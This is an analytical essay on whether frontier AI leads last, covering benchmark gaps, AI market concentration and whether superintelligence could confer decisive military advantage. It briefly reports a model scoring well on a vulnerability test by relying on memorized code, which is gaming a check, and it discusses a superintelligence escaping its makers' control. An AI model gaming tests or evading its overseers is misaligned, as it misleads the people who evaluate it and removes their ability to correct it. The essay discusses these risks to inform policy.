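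On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. But eight days later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI reported the same day that the two models were roughly tied. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had also just taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

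OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days, so both companies must have been working on their new models for months, with similar methods and similar amounts of computing power. A "lead" among the top companies may therefore show little more than which one released first.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The prediction has already failed if it meant a single company, but it has done somewhat better if it meant a small group, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly kept the top places among themselves. Even so, Meta came within about two months of them after a very bad 2025, and the open-weight developers have kept pace a few months behind.

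The forecast was about the models that come after those of 2025 and 2026, so it could still come true. If AI did most AI research, one company might yet pull away. But so far, the feedback loops that could widen a lead haven't been strong enough to do so.

Grogan goes further and argues that open models have already reached frontier performance, so training large models gives no lasting advantage. The measured gaps between open and frontier models contradict the claim about performance. It is more plausible that no single model gives a lasting advantage, since a company has to keep training better ones to stay ahead.

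### What public benchmarks miss

Developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or train them on data that happens to include the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, depend heavily on the choice of test. The second row of the table comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores. The last row comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, which included private tests.

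| Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| UK institute's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 |

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and a US agency may well want to find that American models are ahead. But the British institute also found a larger gap than DeepSeek did.

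The same thing happened in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its launch as the end of that lead. But K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

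The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 76 percent for the leading American models. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Distillation might explain some of the gap, because a model trained on a rival's answers may do well on similar questions and badly on others.

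Memorization can inflate leaders' scores too. The security company Irregular asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code memorized during training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also reports that Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code.

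Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 because it wasn't publicly available. Even Fable 5 was hard to score, since its safeguards sent about 8 percent of the tasks in one index to an older model. If a leader uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that seems four months behind is really seven months behind. Followers may have unreleased models too, but a leader with more computing power can more easily hold one back.

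A lead of the same number of months can become more valuable when AI is improving faster. A few months can already matter a lot in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected organizations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months of the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similarly strong abilities but weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making a free rival look dangerous. But Epoch AI also found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly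 $1,000 each.

### Protecting a lead

Keeping methods secret has usually protected a lead for months rather than years. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but DeepSeek matched an early version of the model about four months later. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out what it did and catch up.

Companies can also make their models harder to distill by hiding the reasoning behind an answer and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with such measures. It is too early to tell how much these defenses will slow competitors. The surest defense is to withhold the model, but a company that earns most of its revenue from new models can't do that for long.

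The evidence on security is thinner, because a company that loses its secrets to a skilled thief may never find out. Ding's conviction may deter other engineers, but it came nearly three years after the copying ended and couldn't get the secrets back.

Export controls on chips have probably done more to protect the American lead over China. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* credits the controls and Nvidia's dominance with giving the United States about ten times China's computing power and a lead of about seven months. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

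A seven-month lead is shorter than one might expect from a tenfold advantage in computing power. Grogan cites estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power has as much as the leader had 17 to 20 months ago. If computing power were all that mattered, China would be about that far behind. This rough calculation suggests that copying and clever engineering have eliminated more than half of the expected lag.

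Chinese companies have also got around the controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on renting, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. This is some of the best evidence that the controls work, though it comes from news reports about a single company over a few months.

In the longer run, the controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips, but these are still far behind Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that this can't make up for the shortage of advanced ones.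 Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure after that.

In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited Kimi K3's launch ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws fit Amodei's estimate better than the headlines. American policy may therefore preserve a lead of several months over China for a while, but it does nothing to protect Anthropic from OpenAI, which can buy the same chips.

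## Whether the AI market goes to one company

A short technical lead can still become a lasting market lead if customers find it hard to leave. A company can also stay ahead technically but lose its customers to cheaper rivals.

The first-mover argument requires finishing first to be worth much more than finishing later, so one company must take most of the AI market and keep it. A concentrated market is not enough. If three companies with similar shares made nearly all AI sales, they would dominate the industry, but finishing third would be worth about as much as finishing first.

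### What usually happens to pioneers

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's 1988 article *First-Mover Advantages* is the standard account of why being first might be an advantage. A pioneer can learn from experience or patent its discoveries before anyone else, buy up scarce resources, and win customers who later find it costly to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer for less than it spent, wait to see what customers want, and overtake it if it is slow to change. In a 1998 follow-up, Lieberman and Montgomery stressed that a company's strengths influence when it enters a market. Companies good at research tend to enter early, while those good at manufacturing or marketing can wait, so pioneers' success may owe more to their skill than to their timing.

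Studies in the 1980s found that pioneers had an average market share of about 30 percent. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis argued in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993) that survivor bias had inflated this figure, because the data covered only surviving companies. If five out of ten pioneers fail and the other five each have 20 percent of their markets, the average share is 20 percent among the survivors but 10 percent among all ten. The earlier studies also relied on companies to report whether they had been first, and people at successful companies tend to remember their company as the pioneer. For example, people often credit Pampers with the first disposable diaper, but Chux was on sale decades earlier.

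Golder and Tellis instead used publications from when each product was new, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed. Pioneers, including those that failed, had an average market share of 10 percent and still led only 11 percent of the categories. Early leaders, the companies that led once a market began to grow quickly, did much better. Only 8 percent failed, and their average share was 28 percent, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

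OpenAI is more like an early leader than a pioneer, since chatbots existed decades before ChatGPT. The study therefore gives some reason to expect ChatGPT to last, but less reason to expect that whoever builds superintelligence first will own the market for it. It is only a rough guide to either, because most of the categories were consumer goods, such as diapers, which can't help develop their successors as AI might.

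### Fixed costs and scale

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop but very little to copy, so a company with more customers has a lower development cost per customer. The development cost also limits how many companies can survive. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, half of that is left after the cost of running the models, and each company must spend $20 billion a year developing new ones. The remaining $100 billion can support at most five companies. In general, the limit is mS/F, where S is total customer spending per year, m is the share left after running costs, and F is each company's yearly development cost.

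If spending doubled but development costs quadrupled, the market could support only two companies. A price war could have the same effect in the original market. If it cut m from a half to a fifth, $40 billion would be left for development, enough for two companies. Falling prices can therefore drive competitors out, even though they are usually a sign of healthy competition.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve a market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. So far, fixed costs seem to have kept the frontier small without reducing it to one company. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues counted the model developers on OpenRouter, a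 marketplace where software makers buy access to hundreds of models. The number with closed models stayed at 10 from April to December 2025. By December, another 75 offered models with published weights.

Running models also has economies of scale, because a large provider can keep its chips busier and negotiate better prices. But this hasn't kept small companies out. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later, and that more than 20 of them offered some of the same open-weight models. If AI is a natural monopoly, the cost of training models is a more likely reason than the cost of running them.

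A shortage of chips makes a monopoly less likely. If the company with the best model has a third of the world's AI chips, it may be unable to serve everyone who wants the model, and the customers it turns away will go to its rivals.

### Learning from users

Economists call the feedback loop between users' data and better models a data flywheel, because each improvement attracts more users, who provide more data.

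Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, work out when a flywheel would tip a market from several equal companies to a monopoly. In their model, a company's stock of useful data, D, grows by ηQ a year, where Q is how much people use its model and η is how much useful data each use provides. A fraction μ of the stock goes out of date each year. The market tips if:

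(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

N is the number of companies and θ measures how readily customers move to a better model. A company that becomes 1 percent more capable attracts θ(1 − 1/N) percent more use. The term γ(1 − α) measures how much extra data speeds up improvement, and δ₂ is the strength of the forces that pull a leader back towards its rivals. Zhang and Zhang assume four companies, θ = 2.5, γ = 1.3 and α = 0.35, which makes θ(1 − 1/N) about 1.9 and γ(1 − α) about 0.8. Their product is about 1.6.

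The formula doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a market becomes more likely to tip as companies get better at collecting data or as the data stays useful for longer. When the stock of data is steady, the amount gained, ηQ, equals the amount lost, μD, so the first term is always 1 and neither factor affects the result. For a given δ₂, the market is more likely to tip when customers switch easily, because a slightly better model then attracts many more users and much more data. Easy switching normally protects customers from a monopoly, but with a strong enough flywheel it could help create one.

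The values in the model are assumptions, and events so far suggest a weak flywheel. ChatGPT has had far more users than any other chatbot for four years, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with far fewer users. But some data may be more useful than other data. Data from a coding tool can record whether a program worked, while a casual conversation often leaves no sign of whether the answer was good. A flywheel might therefore concentrate the market for coding tools but not the rest of the AI market.

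### Switching costs and openness

A business that builds a product on an AI model learns how to get good results from it. Some of that knowledge is useless with another company's model, so the business has a reason not to switch.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model how an established developer would respond. It chooses its fee and how much technical information to publish, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Publishing more makes its model easier to build on, but also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. The best strategy depends on how much its customer learns from using the model:

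| What the customer learns | Fee | Openness | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | High | Full | The customer leaves |
| More | High | Restricted | The customer stays |
| A great deal | Low | Partial | The customer stays |

A developer can charge a customer a low fee at first and earn more later if the customer learns a great deal from using its model. If the customer learns little, keeping that customer would cost the developer too much, so it earns what it can at the start. An early start is therefore most valuable when experience with one model doesn't carry over to another.

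A law that required full openness could backfire in this last case. The developer could no longer keep its customer, so it would have no reason to charge a low fee. The higher fee might discourage the customer from building much. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is greater than the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to another model.

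Switching costs seem low at present. Ramp (2026), an American expense-management company that tracks what its customers buy, says businesses are hesitant to commit to any one AI company. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that he had never seen a software industry in which newcomers could disrupt the leaders so quickly. This could change if companies hand long projects to AI agents that remember how the business works, because changing suppliers would then be more like replacing experienced staff.

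### Bundling and control over suppliers

Google and Microsoft can put AI into products that people already use. Google promotes Gemini through Android, its search engine and its Workspace office software, and Gemini's website traffic grew about two and a half times in the year to September 2026. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows and Office, but Copilot still received only 1.5 percent of visits to chatbot websites that month. That figure excludes use inside Windows and Office. Even so, bundling seems to help a good AI product more than an unpopular one. It also favours companies that were already large, whether or not they build the best AI first.

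Another way to gain control is to sell AI to companies that compete with one's own products. Anthropic, for example, sells both a coding tool and access to the models that rival coding tools use. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a supplier in this position. It could give rivals slower or less reliable service, and would gain by doing so if:

α × m × u × (1 − u + s) > p × ρ × η/q

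The left side is what the supplier gains from customers who move to its own app. It depends on how much the model matters to an app's quality (α), the supplier's profit margin on its app (m), its market share (u) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the income the supplier loses when rivals leave. The price of access is p, ρ is the chance that a rival stays, q is the quality of its service, and η is how strongly quality affects its decision to stay.

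If α is 0.6, m is 10, and the supplier has 30 percent of the market and each rival 20 percent, the left side is about 1.6. If p is 2 and both ρ and q are 0.8, the right side is 2η. Bad service then benefits the supplier only if η is below about 0.8, meaning that making the service 1 percent worse reduces a rival's chance of staying by less than about 0.8 percent. If rivals can easily move to another supplier, η will be higher and the strategy will fail. Cheaper access makes the strategy more attractive, because the supplier has less income to lose.

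A supplier could also keep its best model from rivals altogether. Besanson gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had a good safety reason to restrict because it could carry out cyberattacks. But a company could use the same reason as cover for hurting competitors. This strategy can work even when ordinary models compete, because rivals can't buy anything as good as the withheld model elsewhere.

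The model's main weakness is that it has only one supplier, while the real market has at least three. Cursor built its own AI model on a Chinese open-weight one, which shows that dependent companies have some ability to stop relying on their suppliers.

Competition authorities have worried more about chips and cloud services. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and warned that companies that control essential inputs could restrict access to them. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for those developers to switch clouds. Since then, Anthropic has sold its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it depends less on any one of them, but a start-up with less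 bargaining power might not get the same terms.

### The consumer market

ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot by a wide margin, but its share depends heavily on what one counts. The analytics company Similarweb estimates browser visits to chatbots' websites. Its figures for both Januaries in the table come from Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*. Those for October and September come from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Those for April come from Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* and, for Claude, from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*.

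| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 86% | 5% | – |
| October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% | 2.0% |
| April 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | Nearly 8% |
| September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

ChatGPT's monthly visits rose slightly in 2026, from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, but its rivals grew much faster. ChatGPT has regained a little of its share since April, though.

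ChatGPT looks far more dominant when app use is counted as well. According to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite put its share of visits to the largest AI assistants at 81.4 percent from July to September 2026, compared with 6.8 percent for Claude and 5 percent for Gemini. Graphite counted 61 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, about ten times as many as came through browsers. Most heavy users seem to open the app out of habit, and breaking that habit is harder for a rival than attracting visitors to a website.

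Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. The browser figures for September give about 3,900, while Graphite's give about 6,700. So the market looks like a contest among two or three companies in the browser data, but close to a monopoly in Graphite's. Neither source counts AI built into other products, so both probably understate Google's share.

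### The business market

Businesses account for a larger share of AI companies' revenue than of their customers, and OpenAI has lost its early lead among them. Ramp tracks the share of American businesses in its data that pay each AI company each month. The figures below come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

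| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Under 8% | About 32% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI has grown since Anthropic passed it, so Anthropic's success hasn't come mainly from taking OpenAI's customers. Many businesses pay both companies. In October, 56.8 percent of businesses in the data paid for AI, and the two companies' shares add up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent of businesses, or half of those paying for AI, must therefore have paid both. The share paying SpaceX's AI business also rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in a single month.

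Ramp's customers aren't typical of all businesses, and its figures undercount Google because many companies get Gemini with Workspace at no extra charge. The number of customers is also a poor guide to revenue. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group. A company could lose its lead quickly if a few of these businesses switched to a competitor.

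In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue, but part of its lead, though probably not all of it, may come from accounting. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) notes reports that AI companies record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, one company might record $100 of revenue and another $80.

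The leading AI company has changed even faster among software developers. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models there in December accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them had existed in February. OpenRouter is an unusual part of the market because its main purpose is to make switching easy. It is also small. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates its share of the market at just under 1 percent.

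### Falling prices and imperfect substitutes

The price of a given level of capability has fallen steeply. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price per token fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest group of models and every 1.55 years for the middle group.

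Yet the average price on OpenRouter stayed at about $1 per million input tokens in 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. A developer can therefore keep its prices up only as long as it keeps improving its models. But in Ramp's more recent data, the average price per token fell by 21 percent in the month to October 2026.

Customers don't treat all good models as interchangeable. If they did, they would buy the cheapest, and no developer would earn much. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 percent on a coding test, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent. Programmers on OpenRouter still used Claude more, perhaps because it was better in ways the test didn't measure, or because their tools worked well with it.

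Open-weight models show the same thing on a larger scale. They cost about 87 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, but accounted for only a quarter of usage on OpenRouter in December 2025, down from 45 percent in August. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models appealed to some businesses but had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models still limit what a monopolist could charge, because a customer facing a tenfold price rise could switch to a model a few months behind.

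Price affects use much more when companies offer the same model than when they offer different ones. Among companies running the same open-weight model, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent lower price increases use by about 11 percent. *State of AI* (2026) compares different models and finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That comparison understates the effect of price because better models tend to cost more and attract more users, but the gap between the two estimates is very large.

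New models also take fewer customers from rivals than one might expect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week, partly because one popular coding tool offered it free, but its main competitors kept growing. A market leader probably can't easily take its rivals' customers either, which favours several companies over one.

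It is less clear how many businesses divide their work among suppliers. On Microsoft's cloud service, the share of companies using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those companies did over 90 percent of their work with a single model, and nearly all the popular models there came from OpenAI. Ramp's data is better evidence that businesses use several suppliers, but it doesn't show how each business divides its spending.

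### Who keeps the profits

The company with the most customers may not make the most money. Peterson cites the economist David Teece's argument that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it, such as factories or distribution. In AI, that has mostly meant chips. Nvidia did not need to predict which AI company would win, and it reported a net profit of $31.9 billion for the three months to October 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in less than $18 billion in all of 2025, and both lost money, though Anthropic has since come close to breaking even.

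Nvidia has the closest thing in AI to a winner-take-most position, and it got there by selling chips rather than by building the best model. A race among AI companies benefits Nvidia whoever leads, because every competitor needs more chips. Google depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do because it designs its own chips. Customers have also gained, because they now pay a thousandth of the old price for the same capability.

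Superintelligence could weaken several forces that now keep the market open. Different customers prefer different models today, but they might all choose one that was better at everything. Its owner might also stop selling access and compete with its former customers. AI companies are already looking beyond access fees. Peterson notes that OpenAI's finance chief has proposed payments based on results, and that OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings, an investment business. A company with a superintelligent system could go much further and, for example, design drugs itself instead of charging drug companies to use its model.

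Token prices and chatbot visits would then be poor measures of who was winning. But the AI's owner would need enough chips to do the work, along with laboratories, factories and permission to sell its products, all before a rival built something similar. If the rival caught up four months later, the owner might have several promising drugs but would hardly have had time to test them, let alone take over the drug industry.

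## Whether an AI lead gives control over others

The most ambitious version of the first-mover argument claims that whoever builds superintelligence first could control everyone else, by force or the threat of force. A four-month lead might be long enough to win a war, though it is too short to take over the drug industry. A country might also come to dominate through economic growth, as in Sytsma's model, but that would take years, and its rivals would see it happening.

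Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination, but other writers use the term differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses it for the ability to get one's way in every area indefinitely. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) requires only that a state can disable all other states' nuclear weapons without suffering unacceptable damage. Even if AI gave a country that ability, the advantage might last only until its rivals rebuilt.

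A technical lead gives control only if the leader gets through five steps:

| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| See the lead | The leader knows it is far enough ahead to act |
| Keep control of the AI | The system does what its owner wants, even when it is strong enough to defeat an army |
| Gain the means | The AI produces weapons, cyberattacks or wealth that rivals can't resist |
| Act in time | The leader uses them before rivals catch up, steal the system or attack |
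| Be willing | The leader chooses to dominate others and accepts the risks |

If each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the leader gains control only 17 percent of the time. Better odds at one step can mean worse odds at another. For example, a sudden intelligence explosion would give rivals less time to respond, but it would also give the leader less time to make its system safe.

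### Seeing the lead and controlling the system

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even after DeepSeek published V4 Pro, estimates of how far it trailed American models ranged from two to eight months. Secret military systems would be even harder to compare.

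In 1949, American weather aircraft carrying filter papers picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, though some American officials still didn't want to believe the result. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that advances in AI are unlikely to leave such clear evidence. A leader might therefore have a decisive lead without knowing it, or attack a rival that was much closer behind than it thought.

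The leader also has to control its own system. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to defeat any army could defeat its makers' army too. To give its owner a decisive advantage, it would also have to beat every other advanced AI, so it would probably have improved very quickly. Methods that controlled last month's version might not work on this month's, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones.

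Supporters of racing can reply that nobody needs to overpower a system whose goals match its owner's. That is true, but the owner would have to be very sure that they match, because no army could correct a mistake. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive should worry more about losing control than someone who expects an ordinary technology.

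### How AI might defeat nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer because some of its weapons would probably survive an attack. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of them at once, or stop any surviving weapons from reaching their targets.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could make this possible for the first time in decades. Superhuman AI scientists might invent better missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the leader's main advantage would be its ability to keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than any single weapon.

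Submarines, the hardest nuclear forces to find, show why speed matters. The United States plans to build twelve of its new Columbia class. In a scenario from OpenAI's paper on international security, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, so ten years of research would produce as much progress as a century at the old rate. Before the last submarine entered service, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life.

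Replacing vulnerable weapons would be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and says that existing systems probably can't be modified to protect them from every weakness AI might find. It recommends having many different ways to strike back.

Tan goes further and argues that deterrence would fail altogether. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the rival, I is the cost of the attack and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the attacker needs a gain of more than 122 when its chance of success is 90 percent, and more than 1,020 when it is 50 percent. Tan thinks the loser of an AGI race would have no way to retaliate, so nothing would deter the winner. But this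 assumes that the loser's nuclear weapons no longer work, which the two sides disagree about.

### Why nuclear forces might survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against a decisive advantage, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts with North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it can't safely invade North Korea or make it give up its weapons. That would still be true if AGI made the American economy many times larger.

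An attacker would need a nearly perfect first strike. If a country had 400 warheads and its enemy destroyed 95 percent of them, the remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities. For a 90 percent chance that none survived, the attacker would need a 99.97 percent chance of destroying each warhead, assuming the chances were independent. The attacker could never rehearse against the real target. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy made much the same argument in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, and concluded that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

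A cyberattack could prevent retaliation by disabling the network that connects a country's leaders to all their weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider this perhaps the most plausible way to do it. Fearon proposes isolating the network more thoroughly from other networks and using random codes printed on paper. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its rival recovered.

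The defender has many other options, and some don't require advanced AI. It can add decoys, keep bombers in the air or choose its routes at random. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. A country could also try to smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

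Fearon thinks people who fear a decisive advantage often assume a superintelligence could do anything they can imagine, including get around any defense someone finds. He replies that no intelligence can predict a coin toss it has no information about, or reliably estimate whether an attack with thousands of untested steps would succeed.

This is convincing when a country with a large, well-protected arsenal faces a leader that is a few months ahead. It is less convincing if the lead lasts for years, because the defender's countermeasures also take time to build, and its government may not notice that it needs them. Fearon acknowledges that the speed and effectiveness of countermeasures would depend on politics and organization. His argument also doesn't apply to the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

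### What a partial advantage could do

A leader that couldn't neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons might still gain a great deal. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AI could similarly help a country seize disputed land, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If the leader could disrupt its enemy's military communications while protecting its own, it could temporarily have a very large advantage in a conventional war.

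Nuclear weapons limit how far a country could push the advantage from a lead in AI. Fearon compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The country with the weaker army can still win if it cares more about the outcome. A technical lead would therefore be more useful for taking a distant island than for overthrowing the government in Beijing or Washington.

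Militaries also have to manufacture new weapons and train soldiers to use them. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the same collection, expects militaries to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. A four-month lead in software could end before the leader built its first large batch of weapons. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software can spread almost immediately.

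*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates why the size of the lead matters by imagining that AI advances through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could defeat one at level 29. The first country to reach AGI might therefore gain no decisive advantage if its rivals were close behind.

Rivals could also steal the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level could stop the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. AI might help companies improve their security, but reaching the top levels would probably take longer than a few months.

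Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival a few months behind could still be many levels of capability behind if AI began improving itself quickly. This is the best argument for a decisive advantage, and it depends on the feedback loops that could widen a technical lead. The leader would also have to turn its better software into military power within those few months, without losing control of the software.

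### Whether rivals would attack first

A government that feared becoming helpless might attack a rival's data centers or chip factories before the rival finished a superintelligence, and hope that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a leader could avoid this:

- Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the leader would have less reason to race.
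- The leader might hide its progress. But a large project uses a great deal of electricity and equipment, and employs many people.
- Its rivals might think they could still win. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

They also argue that good security can make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's research may decide that an attack is its only chance.

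Secrecy is a better option than they suggest if progress comes mainly from new ideas, which are much harder to see than data centers. A sudden breakthrough might also happen too fast for a rival's government to agree on a response. But both possibilities are more dangerous for everyone else, and a nervous rival might attack earlier because it knows it might get no warning.

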